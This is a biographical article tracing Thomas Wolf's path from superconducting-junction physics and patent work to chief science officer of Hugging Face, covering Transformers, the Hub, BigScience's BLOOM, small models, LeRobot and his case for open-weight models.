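# Thomas Wolf: from physics and patent law to chief science officer of Hugging Face

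## Physics and patent law, before 2016

Thomas Wolf, a French physicist and former patent attorney, is chief science officer of Hugging Face, the AI company he founded in 2016 with Clément Delangue and Julien Chaumond. In September 2026 the company agreed to be sold to the chip maker Nvidia. Hugging Face runs the Hub, a website where people publish and download AI models, datasets and demonstration programs. Many of these models are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, or a missing one. A language model stores what it learns as numbers called weights, often billions of them, and anyone who has the weights and the code can run the model. Some companies keep their weights secret, while others publish them for anyone to download. Published weights are called open weights, whether or not the training data and code come with them.

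Wolf came to AI after two other careers. The fullest outline of them is his own first-person biography, *Thomas Wolf*, on the Panathenea festival's speaker page. He had written video games and other software from early on, but he studied physics. After graduating from École Polytechnique, a leading engineering school near Paris, he worked on laser-plasma interactions at the BELLA Center of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Physicists there fire short, very intense laser pulses into plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost electrons. Each pulse creates a wave that accelerates electrons, giving them as much energy in a few centimetres as a conventional accelerator does over a far longer distance. Wolf gives no dates for his studies or his work at the laboratory.

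MIT accepted Wolf as a doctoral student, but he took his doctorate in Paris, in statistical and quantum physics, at what is now Sorbonne University and at ESPCI, a school of physics and chemistry. The press has sometimes got this wrong. VentureBeat, reporting in 2025 on his essay *The Einstein AI model*, described him as a straight-A student "who attended MIT". The essay mentions "getting accepted to MIT for PhD" but doesn't say where he went instead, which probably explains the error.

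An independent record supports the Paris version. LPEM, the Physics and Materials Laboratory at ESPCI, lists a T. Wolf among its doctoral students in its *2007-2012 Scientific Report*. His thesis title translates from French as "Study of high-Tc Josephson nanojunctions and superconducting nanowires for terahertz applications". The laboratory's students registered at Pierre and Marie Curie University, which became part of Sorbonne University in 2018. The list doesn't include supervisors or defence dates, but Nicolas Bergeal and Jérôme Lesueur ran the research on these junctions, so one of them probably supervised the thesis. If Wolf's five years as a patent attorney ran up to 2016, he must have finished around 2011.

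Wolf also says he did this work for the DGA, the French defence procurement agency, and for Thales, a defence and electronics company. The laboratory's partners include a joint unit of Thales and the national research centre CNRS, which is consistent with his account. Only his own statement supports the DGA's involvement.

### Making a junction by damaging a superconductor

A superconductor is a material that carries current without resistance below a critical temperature, because its electrons then move in pairs. A Josephson junction consists of two superconductors with a weak link between them, which in the description of IEMN (2026), an electronics institute in Lille, is an insulator or an ordinary metal. Pairs can cross the link, so a small current flows with no voltage at all. Push the current above a critical value and a voltage V appears, together with an oscillation inside the junction.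 Its frequency f obeys

V = f · Φ₀

where Φ₀, the flux quantum, is a constant of nature. One millivolt corresponds to about 484 gigahertz, so roughly two millivolts bring the oscillation to a terahertz, a thousand gigahertz. Terahertz waves lie between microwaves and infrared light, in a range that is awkwardly fast for ordinary electronics. Hence the "terahertz applications" of the thesis title.

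The Paris group worked with YBCO, a ceramic of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen that superconducts below about 90 kelvin (−183 °C). Liquid nitrogen is cold enough for that, whereas older superconductors need liquid helium, which is much colder and more expensive. But good junctions were hard to make in YBCO. *High Tc Josephson nanoJunctions made by ion irradiation*, a 2006 paper by Lesueur, Bergeal and colleagues that predates Wolf's part in the work, reported that two decades of effort had not produced a fully reliable technology for complex circuits. Defects in the YBCO crystal lower its critical temperature, and enough of them make it an insulator. The group used this effect to make junctions by damaging a chosen part of a single piece of superconductor instead of joining two pieces.

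This takes two rounds of irradiation. In the first, the researchers cover a YBCO film 150 nanometres thick with gold in the shape of the circuit and bombard it with oxygen ions, about 5 × 10¹⁵ per square centimetre. The film becomes insulating wherever the gold is missing. A superconducting path survives beneath the gold, including a bridge one to five micrometres wide. The researchers then strip the gold from the bridge, coat the sample with a protective polymer, and open a 20-nanometre-wide slit in the polymer across the bridge. They send a second dose of ions, roughly a hundred times weaker, through the slit. The strip below stays conducting but its critical temperature drops, which makes it the weak link.

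*Josephson oscillation linewidth of ion-irradiated YBa2Cu3O7 junctions* (Sharafiev, Malnou and colleagues, 2016) describes how one such device behaved as it cooled. At 84 kelvin the undamaged film became superconducting, but the strip did not. At 55 kelvin current began to cross the strip without resistance, although the strip's own critical temperature was only about 20 kelvin. Pairs of electrons leak into the strip from both sides, and once the sample is cold enough they survive the crossing. Physicists call this the proximity effect. Below about 20 kelvin the strip itself superconducts, and the device stops behaving as a proper junction. The useful range is therefore between about 20 and 55 kelvin, and the researchers can shift it by changing the ion dose.

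These junctions can detect terahertz waves. Such waves oscillate too fast for ordinary amplifiers, so the detector combines the incoming signal with a reference wave of nearly the same frequency. Because the junction's response is strongly non-linear, it also produces a wave at the difference between the two frequencies, which is low enough for standard microwave instruments. In one test, a 14-gigahertz signal and a 20-gigahertz reference gave an output at 6 gigahertz. By 2012 LPEM had shown the principle between 20 and 140 gigahertz and expected to reach a terahertz soon. Four years later the group was still reporting operation up to about 400 gigahertz. One persistent obstacle was that a single junction has a resistance of a few ohms, while the microwave circuits around it are built for 50, so much of the signal is lost where they connect.

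The junctions can also perform logic. A superconducting ring holds magnetic flux only in whole multiples of Φ₀, so the presence or absence of one quantum of flux can represent a one or a zero. Junctions let the quanta in and out, and each passage produces a very short voltage pulse. Engineers call this rapid single flux quantum logic, or RSFQ. It is fast and uses little energy per switching operation, according to a description of doctoral projects from ParisTech, a network of French engineering schools. The circuits are very hard to manufacture because all their junctions have to switch at nearly the same current. Lesueur and colleagues had kept the spread in that current to between 5 and 10 percent in most practical cases. They had also designed a first circuit of six to eight junctions, a switch that changes state at every incoming pulse and so halves the pulse rate.

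The one physics paper with a T. Wolf as first author is "YBCO Josephson junctions and striplines for RSFQ circuits made by ion irradiation", which appeared in 2013 with Bergeal and Lesueur among the co-authors. Striplines are the flat conductors that link the junctions. The attribution to Thomas Wolf is safe, although the surname is common and the byline has only an initial. The T. Wolf in the laboratory's thesis list worked on the same junctions with the same two researchers. *Ion-irradiated YBa2Cu3O7 Josephson arrays* (Sharafiev, Malnou and colleagues, 2017) cites the 2013 paper and, in its acknowledgements, thanks "Thomas Wolf" by his full name for one of its graphs. By the same reasoning, he is the T. Wolf listed as a co-author on a 2012 paper about terahertz detection.

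That graph shows some of his laboratory work, or at least some of the data he worked with. It covers bridges with slits from 20 to 5,000 nanometres wide. As the slit widens, the temperature at which the two sides couple falls, then levels off somewhere between 200 and 500 nanometres. Past that point the damaged strip acts as a poorer superconductor. Sharafiev and colleagues needed this limit because they had found that eight closely spaced slits acted as a single junction 880 nanometres long, well beyond it. They could not fully explain the result. T. Wolf is listed once more as a co-author, affiliated with the laboratory, on *HTS Josephson junctions arrays for high-frequency mixing* (Sharafiev, Malnou and colleagues, 2018). He had been at Hugging Face for about two years by then, so the paper probably drew on work from his student days. The laboratory was also changing its methods, and Couëdo,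 Amari and colleagues (2019) made their junctions with a focused helium ion beam.

In his 2025 essay, Wolf calls himself a "pretty average, underwhelming, mediocre researcher" and uses his time as a physicist to support an argument about what AI can do for science. He writes that school was easy because he could see where the teacher was going and predict the exam questions. In the laboratory, he could not invent ideas that were not already in a book, except for rather useless variations on known theories. "I was a bad scientist", he said in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Building the “App Store” for Robots*. He could prove a theorem he was given, but had no idea what would be interesting to explore next.

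His publications show that he did competent doctoral work within a programme that others had designed. That is consistent with what he says, but it is also true of most doctoral students, so it is not enough to judge whether his self-criticism is fair. He faults himself only on finding new questions, which is a different skill from producing papers on schedule.

Wolf told Sequoia Capital that much of the best theory of superconductors came from Soviet researchers, and that as a physicist he had to track it down in old Soviet journals, some of it still in Russian. He dates his interest in open science to that frustrating search.

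### Patent attorney

After his doctorate, Wolf wanted a change from the slow pace of physics experiments. Leaving research was common at LPEM, where about 40 percent of doctoral graduates went straight to private companies. Wolf made the less usual move to an intellectual property firm, Cabinet Plasseraud in Paris. He took a law degree at Panthéon-Sorbonne University and, by his own account, worked as a patent attorney for five years, for both start-ups and large companies.

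A patent attorney drafts patent applications and argues for them before a patent office. An application has to explain how an invention works and define, in numbered claims, what the owner may forbid others to do. An examiner will object to claims broad enough to cover something old or obvious, but competitors can avoid claims that are too narrow. The attorney answers the examiner's objections and, after the grant, may have to defend the patent against rivals who oppose it. Attorneys also advise clients on whether an idea is patentable and whether their own product would infringe someone else's patent. This work requires a close understanding of the technology, so firms hire scientists for it. Casalonga's *Thomas Boucheteau*, the profile of an attorney at another French firm, describes a route much like Wolf's, from a science doctorate in 2011 to a diploma in industrial property law and a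 first job at the firm in 2013.

The sources differ on his exact title. In the Sequoia Capital interview Wolf says he was a lawyer, and TWIML AI's *Big Science and Embodied Learning at Hugging Face with Thomas Wolf* (2022) calls him a "patent lawyer". Both terms are loose, since lawyers and patent attorneys belong to separate professions in France. DataTalks.Club's speaker profile, *Thomas Wolf*, calls him a European Patent Attorney, a formal qualification that normally requires passing a demanding examination. The European Patent Office publishes a list of those entitled to represent clients before it. An entry there would be better evidence than the speaker profile, which also places his law degree at Sorbonne University, a different institution from Panthéon-Sorbonne. The later biography in AI Engineer's *Thom Wolf* matches Wolf's account of the degree and the firm, but describes the job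 only as work in intellectual property law.

### "Re-branded statistical physics"

By 2015 many of the start-ups he advised worked on machine learning, and through them he encountered the mathematics behind it. He found it familiar, and writes in the Panathenea biography that most of the methods, equations and tools "were just re-branded statistical physics approaches".

Statistical physics deals with systems of so many particles that one can only give probabilities for their states. For a system at temperature T, the Boltzmann distribution gives the probability of a state i with energy Eᵢ:

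pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/kT) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ/kT)

Here k is a constant that converts temperature into energy, and the sum runs over all possible states so that the probabilities add up to one. Low-energy states are more likely, but as the temperature rises, the probabilities of the states become more equal.

A language model faces a similar task at every step. It computes a score sᵢ for each possible next piece of text, and the scores have to become probabilities. The softmax function does this:

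pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

The two formulas are identical if the score is minus the energy and k is one. Engineers kept the name "temperature" for T. If three candidate words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1. At T = 2 they are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so the order is the same but the top word is less likely. As T falls towards zero, the model picks the top word every time, much as a cold system settles into its lowest energy state. At very high T, each word has a probability of about a third.

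The Boltzmann distribution and softmax are alike in derivation as well as notation. If only the average energy of a system is known, the probabilities that assume nothing further are those with the greatest entropy, and these form the Boltzmann distribution. Fixing the average score instead of the average energy yields softmax by the same derivation, so a physicist who understands the Boltzmann distribution has little left to learn about softmax.

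But softmax is only the last step of the computation. In physics, the energies follow from the forces between particles, a thermometer can measure the temperature, and the formula holds because the system has reached equilibrium with its surroundings. None of this applies to a language model, where the scores come from the weights and the user picks T to make the output more or less varied. The hard part is finding weights that produce good scores, and the Boltzmann distribution doesn't help with finding them. Success depends on the design of the network, the text, and a training procedure that adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. That procedure draws more on calculus and optimisation than on the physics of heat.

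Wolf could have picked stronger examples. In the 1980s researchers openly based neural networks on models from statistical physics, including one called the Boltzmann machine, and two pioneers of that work, John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton, won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The field did borrow from physics, though "most" and "just" overstate how much. The remark is easier to accept as an explanation of why a former physicist felt at home so quickly. Wolf began to teach himself the subject from books and online courses, and about a year later a friend asked him to join Hugging Face.

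## From a chatbot for teenagers to a platform for sharing models

The friend was Julien Chaumond, an engineer who had worked at the French economy ministry and who played in a band with Wolf. Chaumond's partner in the venture was Clément Delangue, who had worked on products and marketing for several start-ups. One of them, Moodstocks, made a phone app that recognised objects through the camera.

The fullest account of how the three came together is Eifling's *Open-Sourcing the Future of AI*, a profile of Delangue for the venture firm Sequoia Capital, which has invested in Hugging Face. In 2016 Delangue and Chaumond signed up for an online Stanford engineering course and gathered a study group of about three dozen people, including Wolf. By the end of the course they had asked him to work with them. In Snorkel AI's *Productionizing ML Research With Thomas Wolf* (2021), Wolf doesn't mention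 the study group and says that Chaumond "started HuggingFace in New York" and invited him to build the science team. *Hugging Face*, a company analysis by Osman, Sewell and Balasinorwala for the venture firm Contrary, cites Chaumond as saying that Wolf was an old friend from engineering school.

These versions are compatible if Delangue and Chaumond had the idea and Wolf joined them within months, since start-ups often give the title of co-founder to people who join that early. A 2017 Vice article credits the company's first product to Delangue and Chaumond alone. The three have kept the same roles since Wolf joined: Delangue is chief executive, Chaumond runs the technology and Wolf runs the science.

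### An AI friend

That first product was a chatbot for teenagers, which reached Apple's App Store in March 2017. Users chatted and swapped jokes and selfies with an artificial friend named after the hugging-face emoji. It asked if they had slept well, and used their tone to choose what news to bring up or animated image to send. McQuarrie (2017), in *'Hugging Face' is a Mobile Chat Bot That Offers Companionship*, describes the app's levels, points and achievements. According to NVIDIA's *Cheeky AI Chatbot Wants to be your BFF*, the chatbot used several separate models to analyse sentiment, emotion, sarcasm and images.

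The bot had no practical use, and Delangue was proud of that. He told VentureBeat that the team had made a mistake when it tried to make the bot smarter and more accurate, because users did not stay any longer. The company then had five employees and $1.2 million from investors, including the basketball player Kevin Durant. After it raised another $4 million, Delangue told Cheddar that the company would not need to earn money for a few years.

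It is hard to tell how well the app did, because nearly all the figures come from the company. In his launch post on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, Delangue wrote that a few thousand teenagers had exchanged more than a million messages with the bot in six months of private testing, and that over 30 percent of users had expressed some emotional attachment to it. He also told VentureBeat that the bot drew 50 interactions a day, presumably per user. But a million messages among a few thousand people is only a few hundred each, which is about a week of use at that rate, so most of the testers either joined late or soon lost interest.

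Use of the chatbot did grow. The company press release *Hugging Face's artificial intelligence wants to become your artificial BFF* (PR Newswire, 2018) reports 200 million messages by July 2018, with over a million more each day. Eifling later gives a total of more than a billion. If the app closed around the end of 2019, reaching that total would have required about 1.5 million messages a day after July 2018, which is plausible for a growing app.

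One early user on Product Hunt found the bot "a little formulaic". A writer at Vice complained that the app required a selfie, and that its privacy policy let some information go to third parties for marketing. Delangue answered that teenagers communicate emotions through selfies.

### Teaching a model to chat

Wolf's science team worked on a harder problem, building a program that could talk about anything. Chatbots of the time contradicted themselves, forgot what the other person had just said, and fell back on replies like "I don't know". In *TransferTransfo*, Wolf, Sanh and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce these faults by starting from a model pretrained on general text.

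They started with GPT, which OpenAI had published with its weights in 2018. GPT is a transformer, a neural network design from 2017 that most language models now build on. It turns each piece of text into a list of numbers and passes the lists through 12 layers. In each layer, every piece takes in information from the pieces most relevant to it. OpenAI had trained GPT to predict the next word using about 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romances. Wolf told Sequoia Capital that any two characters in GPT's stories would end up falling in love.

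The team then trained GPT further on PERSONA-CHAT, a collection of conversations between paid volunteers. Each volunteer received a short invented profile, with lines such as "I like to ski" or "I have four children", and chatted with a stranger while playing that person. For every reply, the model got the speaker's profile and the last few turns of the conversation. Books have no such structure, so the team labelled each piece of text as part of the profile, the speaker's words or the partner's.

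Training had two objectives. One was GPT's original task of predicting the next piece of text. For the other, the model saw the true reply alongside a few replies taken at random from other conversations, and had to pick the true one. Each objective yields an error, or loss, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The team minimised a weighted sum of the two:

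L = 2 · L(next piece) + L(right reply)

The first term trains the model to write fluently. The second trains it to take the whole conversation into account, since a fluent reply can still be wrong. In conversation, the finished model generated several replies and ranked them by both criteria. Giving the second more weight kept the replies closer to the model's profile but made the conversation less varied. This extra training took about ten hours on four graphics processors, far less than training a language model from scratch.

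The team entered the model in ConvAI2, a competition at the NeurIPS conference of 2018 with 23 entrants. The organisers used three automatic measures. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word:

perplexity = exp(−(1/m) Σ log p(wᵢ))

where p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of the m words a person actually wrote. A perplexity of 16 means that the model was as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words. The other two measures were how often the model picked the true reply out of 20, and how many words its own reply shared with the true one, a score called F1. Paid judges then chatted with the best entries and rated them from 1 to 4. The results are in the report by Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*:

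| | Perplexity (lower is better) | True reply picked out of 20 | Shared words (F1) | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 16.28 | 80.7% | 19.5 | 2.68 |
| Lost in Conversation | – | 17.1% | 17.77 | 3.11 |
| Organisers' best baseline | 29.8 | 55.2% | 16.18 | 2.44 |
| Human | – | – | – | 3.48 |

Hugging Face came first on every automatic measure by a wide margin. But human ratings decided the grand prize, which went to Lost in Conversation, a team that had also built on GPT. Wolf has since spoken of "winning a NLP competition", which is true only of the automatic round.

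The organisers read the conversations to find out why. The Hugging Face model asked too many questions. In 100 conversations it began a reply with a word like "what" or "where" 107 times, while humans did so 12 times. None of the automatic measures could detect this, because they score one reply at a time. F1 was especially weak, since a program that always answered "i am you to do and your is like" would have scored 19.6 and beaten every entrant.

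These scores are only of historical interest now, but the method lasted. The team took a model that someone else had trained at great expense and adapted it cheaply to its own task, an approach other researchers were discovering at the same time. To do this with GPT, the team had first rewritten OpenAI's code for PyTorch, the programming framework it preferred, and published the result for anyone to use.

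### BERT in PyTorch

Google's researchers described BERT, another pretrained transformer, in October 2018. GPT predicts each word from the words before it, whereas BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides. This makes BERT poorly suited to generating text but very good at tasks such as sorting documents or finding the answer to a question in a passage, and it broke records on many of them. Google had written it for its own framework, TensorFlow, but many researchers worked in PyTorch.

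To convert a model, programmers rewrite the network in the other framework, copy every table of weights into it, and check that both versions give the same output. A small mistake can leave a model that runs but performs worse. Wolf knew how frustrating such work could be. He told Sequoia Capital that he once tried to reproduce a paper from the AI company DeepMind and found that "it just doesn't work", because researchers don't publish all the tricks of the trade. People who have the working code and weights don't have to guess what those tricks were.

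Eifling writes that the team had BERT running in PyTorch within a week and then gave the code away. The dates support this if the week is counted from Google's release of the BERT code and weights at the end of October, not from the paper of 11 October. *Hugging Face Transformers*, an unsigned history of the project from Brevis Research, dates the first mention of the PyTorch version on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, to 7 November.

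The project was first called pytorch-pretrained-BERT. In the first half of 2019 the team added GPT, its successor GPT-2 and several other models, so the name no longer fitted. In July it became pytorch-transformers, and Wolf announced the new version on Hacker News. In September it added support for TensorFlow and became Transformers. Wolf says "we" when he talks about the conversion, so it is unclear how much of the early code was his. But he was one of the project's public faces, and he is the first of 22 authors on the paper about it, *Transformers* (Wolf, Debut and colleagues, 2019).

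### One command for many models

The Transformers library is free software for loading, running and training pretrained models. The paper uses the example of FlauBERT, a version of BERT trained on French text. A programmer loads it with one line:

`model = AutoModel.from_pretrained("flaubert/flaubert_base_uncased")`

The library looks up the name on Hugging Face's website and downloads a small file of settings and a large file of weights. The settings give the type of network, the number of layers and their size. The library uses them to build the network, which can't process French until the library loads the weights into it. The library also keeps a copy of the files on the computer so that the model loads faster next time.

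The network works only with numbers, so a second line loads the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces and replaces each piece with its number in a fixed list. A common word is usually one piece, while a rare one like "anticonstitutionnellement" becomes several. Every model has its own list, so a program that loads the wrong tokenizer may still run, but the model will receive nonsense.

For each piece of text, FlauBERT returns a list of 768 numbers that represent its meaning in context. The programmer adds a last layer, called a head, to turn these numbers into an answer. One kind of head sorts texts into categories, such as friendly and angry reviews, and another marks the answer to a question in a passage. A new head has to be trained on labelled examples, but a few thousand are often enough because the rest of the network is already trained on the language.

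Researchers had long published code with their papers, but each group's code worked differently, and getting a single model running could take days. With the library, a programmer could switch models by changing the model's name in the code, and compare five in an afternoon. Companies saved the cost of pretraining, which could run to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Behind this common interface, the team deliberately gave most models their own file of code, even where that meant repeating the same lines many times. Programmers usually avoid such repetition because a correction then has to be made in many places. Wolf told Snorkel AI that the choice made it easy to add new models, and anyone who wants to understand or change one model has only one file to read. He credits the Google library tensor2tensor for the idea of separate tokenizers, and AllenNLP, a library from the Allen Institute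 for AI, for the idea of sharing trained weights. His one regret was that the team had at first thought tokenizers unimportant and later found it painful to separate them from the models.

The Hub grew out of the loading command. Fetching a model by name requires a place to store the models, and that place could also hold models that Hugging Face had not chosen. The company let anyone open an account and upload a tokenizer, a network and a head, which others could then load with the same line of code. Since the settings describe the network, the website could also run many of the models itself, so visitors could try them without writing code.

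By mid-2020 users had uploaded 2,097 models, and over 400 people outside the company had contributed to the library. The Allen Institute used the Hub to distribute SciBERT, a model for scientific text. Plotly, a company that makes data dashboards, found a program there to summarise documents and used it without training anything. New models attracted more visitors, which made the Hub a better place to publish. By January 2026, according to Osman and colleagues, the Hub held over 2.4 million models.

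### A change of plan

The founders had not planned this. At the launch in 2017, Delangue told VentureBeat that the company would focus on the AI friend "for the next few years", and the company was still advertising the chatbot in July 2018, three months before BERT. In *The Past, Present and Future of Hugging Face with Thomas Wolf*, Wolf told Sharma that the change "happened organically" after the team published some research code that became unexpectedly popular. *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026) reports that when Nvidia agreed to buy the company in 2026, Wolf wrote that the founders "certainly did not anticipate" such growth.

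Chaumond and Wolf differ on the turning point. Chaumond names the release of BERT, after which the company formally changed course in 2019. Wolf told Sharma that BERT was "the real game-changer", but he told Sequoia Capital that GPT was the reason the company stopped being "a game company". Both accounts can be true, since the team learned how to convert and share a model by working on GPT, and saw from the response to BERT how many people wanted one.

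The founders may also have had a less flattering reason for giving up the chatbot. Delangue had found that a more accurate bot did not keep teenagers chatting for longer, so improvements to Wolf's models mattered less and less to the company's own product, while other programmers wanted what the science team was making. None of the founders gives this as a reason, but it would explain why they gave up an app with millions of messages a day, or close to it.

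Wolf says the founders made the decision when they were about to raise money again, and in December 2019 they raised $15 million for the library. Lux Capital, the lead investor, cited over a million installations and more than 1,000 companies using the software in their products in its announcement, *Our Investment in Hugging Face*. At the time, Hugging Face had 15 employees and almost no income, and it was giving the library away for free.

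### Earning money from free software

The library's licence allows anyone to use, change and sell it, so Hugging Face can't charge for it. Instead, the company sells services around it, which it began doing only in 2021. Most visitors pay nothing. Osman and colleagues list a personal subscription at $9 a month and team accounts from $20 per user. Customers can also rent computers to run their models, from $0.033 an hour, or about $24 a month for the smallest machine running day and night. Large companies pay more for private versions of the Hub, where they can control who sees what, and for help from Hugging Face's engineers.

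This is a common way to earn money from open-source software. The free part brings in users at little cost, and some of their employers later need security, support or computing power. But competitors can sell the same things. Cloud companies, for example, also rent out computers, where customers can run the free library without paying Hugging Face.

Osman and colleagues estimated revenue at about $10 million in 2021, $15 million in 2022 and $70 million in 2023, though the last figure is an annual rate rather than the year's actual income. In August 2023 investors led by the software company Salesforce invested $235 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion, about a third of the price that Nvidia agreed to pay three years later. The valuation was more than 60 times the estimated revenue, so the investors were mostly paying for the Hub's position and expected growth. An employee later said in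 the Reuters Institute's *This journalist wants you to try open-source AI* that the company had made a profit in the latest quarter.

The people who upload models get no share of this. Eric Hartford, who made a popular open-weight model called Dolphin, told Forlini it was unfortunate that Hugging Face had never found a way for them to earn money. "If I got a dollar for every download of Dolphin I'd be rich", he said. Uploaders do get free storage and a large audience, and many publish for reasons other than money, but the Hub is valuable largely because of what they upload.

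## Research and public arguments as chief science officer

Hugging Face's main product is the Hub, a website for other people's models. Delangue runs the business and usually speaks for it, and Chaumond is responsible for the Hub's technology. An interviewer at Sequoia Capital described Wolf's job as helping the company invest in "moonshots" a year or two ahead of the field. His teams train models, clean data, write textbooks and, since 2024, work on robots, and they give most of the results away.

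Wolf has idealistic and commercial reasons for this. He thinks the knowledge of how to train a model should be as easy to get as general relativity, which anyone can learn from a book. He also points out that people who learn to train good models publish them on the Hub, so the company has more to offer. For example, his team published FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web text for training language models, with a long account of how it filtered the text. According to Wolf, the makers of Qwen, a Chinese family of models, used FineWeb.

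His own share of the work is harder to establish. His speaker biography for the RAISE Summit, an AI conference, credits him with "creating and/or advising" seven software libraries, which could mean anything from writing the code to giving occasional advice. His role in BigScience is much clearer, since he started and chaired the project.

### BigScience and BLOOM

In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, but did not release the weights. Few universities could afford to train anything similar. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that EleutherAI was the only non-corporate organisation outside China developing large language models at the time. Wolf began BigScience in 2021 after talks with the managers of France's public supercomputers, who granted the project time on one of them, Jean Zay. Hugging Face and language researchers in France formed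 the core, and the project then opened to everyone else. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, including lawyers, philosophers and anthropologists, though only hundreds contributed directly. The participants split into 30 working groups.

Most large models of the time were trained mainly on English text. BigScience assembled 1.61 terabytes of text from 498 datasets, in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. English still made up about 30 percent, some African languages made up only a tiny share, and German, Russian and Japanese were missing. The model, BLOOM, had 176 billion weights, one billion more than GPT-3. BigScience trained it on 384 graphics processors from March to July 2022 and published the weights in July.

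Le Scao and colleagues call its performance "competitive". In HELM, a broad comparison by Stanford researchers, BLOOM was about as accurate in English as the original GPT-3, by then two years old, and less accurate than newer closed models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Part of the gap was the price of learning 46 languages. Another part came from a decision that looked sensible in 2021 and had become a mistake by the time training started. The computing needed to train a model is roughly

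C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of pieces of text. In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that, for a fixed C, the best results come from about 20 pieces of text per weight. BLOOM had 366 billion pieces for 176 billion weights, or about two. By their rule, the same computing would have been better spent on a model of about 57 billion weights and 1.1 trillion pieces of text. GPT-3 had the same flaw, so BigScience had copied its model's size along with its error.

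The size also meant that few could run BLOOM, although anyone could download it. At two bytes per weight, the model needs 352 gigabytes of memory, which means at least five of the largest processors of the day.

Other critics objected to the licence. BigScience released BLOOM under a Responsible AI License, which forbids uses such as giving medical advice, predicting whether a person will commit a crime, and passing off the model's text as human writing. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, doesn't accept licences that restrict what people use software for. By that definition, BLOOM has open weights but isn't open source. The restrictions are also hard to enforce, since nobody can see how people use a model after downloading it.

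BLOOM was soon outdated. In February 2023 Meta's LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most tests with 13 billion weights. Other parts of BigScience lasted longer. One group rewrote existing datasets as plain instructions and used them to train T0, which often did better than GPT-3 at a sixteenth of its size. Training on instructions soon became standard. The paper lists Wolf in this group and among the organisers and main contributors. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion adapted BLOOM's licence. Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow ran a similar open project, BigCode, for models that write programs.

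### Smaller models and cheaper robots

Hugging Face had moved far from BLOOM by July 2025, when it published SmolLM3. The model has 3 billion weights and was trained on 11.2 trillion pieces of text, more than 3,700 per weight. That is far above the 20 per weight in DeepMind's rule, which only makes the best use of the training budget. A small model needs less computing each time it runs, so training it for much longer can be worthwhile. SmolLM3 fits on a laptop, handles six European languages, and can either answer at once or write out its reasoning first. When it came out, it beat models of the same size from Meta and Alibaba and came close to some with 4 billion weights. The team also published the data mixture and training settings so others could repeat the work. Wolf is one of more than 20 listed authors, so his own contribution is unclear.

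At the 2025 Slush conference in Finland, Wolf argued that the future of AI is small and efficient and for now comes from China, according to The Stack's *Hugging Face's Thomas Wolf*. He was more cautious when he spoke to Sequoia Capital, saying he expected people to use a small local model for most tasks and a large one for problems that need long reflection.

Robotics was a bigger departure. Wolf told Sequoia Capital that university laboratories, including Stanford's, had begun to show robots that could tie knots, fold clothes and cook after training on very little data. He thought the hardware had been good enough for years and that robots lacked software that could adapt. In 2024 Hugging Face started LeRobot, a free library meant to do for robots what Transformers had done for language models.

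The usual method is imitation. A person guides a robot arm through a task while cameras and sensors record it. At each moment t the recording contains an observation oₜ, made up of the images and the positions of the joints, and the movement aₜ that the person chose. A network π learns to predict the movement from the observation. In the simplest version, training reduces the average error

L = (1/n) Σ |aₜ − π(oₜ)|

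over the n moments in the recordings. LeRobot supplies the networks, a common format for the recordings and the code that drives the motors. The team also designed an arm, the SO-100, which people can print and assemble for about $100.

Language models could learn from the whole internet, but there is no comparable collection of robot movements. Recording more movements in one place doesn't help much, because a robot that works well in one room may fail in the next. Wolf gives the example of a change from red walls to green. He hopes that thousands of robot owners in different homes will record tasks and share them on the Hub. He has also been urging robot makers to publish their software, which he thinks they can afford to do because they make their money from hardware.

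In April 2025 Hugging Face bought Pollen Robotics, a company in Bordeaux whose humanoid robot sold for about $70,000. Wolf says Hugging Face went into hardware because LeRobot had succeeded, but he didn't want expensive humanoids. He says motors make up about 70 percent of a robot's price and a humanoid may need 60 of them, so he doubts the price can fall below about $10,000. He doesn't want a world where the rich own three robots and everyone else has none. Pollen's first product after the sale was Reachy Mini, a small robot with a moving head that costs about $300. Earlier toy robots came with five or ten behaviours and became boring once the owner had tried them all. Reachy Mini's owners can write new behaviours and share them, much like phone apps.

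Wolf admits that there is "no, like, real proof" that families want such a thing. In late summer 2025 he said the LeRobot community had 6,000 to 10,000 people, and that many investors had bought an arm just to see what robotics was about. The comparison with the Transformers library is also weak in one respect, because BERT ran the same way on every computer, whereas a network trained on one arm in one room may be useless on another. Until that changes, sharing robot models will be less useful than sharing language models was.

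### The case for open models

Robots also gave Wolf a new argument for open weights. A robot that depends on a distant server may run into a child when the connection drops, so he wants the model to run on the machine itself or close to it. His more familiar arguments are that a company with its own copy of a model can keep its data private, adapt the model to a task its makers never thought of, and refuse updates. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, many people wanted to keep GPT-4o, some because their applications already worked well with it. BERT's users don't have this problem, and Wolf says many people still use it. He expects cost to matter more later, since he thinks few companies are trying to save money on AI yet.

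Wolf argues that companies publish their models' weights when they have nothing to lose. A newcomer like the French company Mistral gets known that way, and Chinese companies publish models in the West because hardly anyone there would buy access to them. Pride also plays a part. Wolf says that when the Chinese company Zhipu stopped publishing, people no longer wanted to work there, and it soon went back to open models. He expected open models to stay close behind closed ones, and so far they have. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) puts the usual estimate of the gap at three to six months. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese models account for 41 percent of downloads from the Hub. But by Wolf's logic, a company may stop publishing once it has paying customers to lose, so the supply of good open models depends on new challengers continuing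 to appear.

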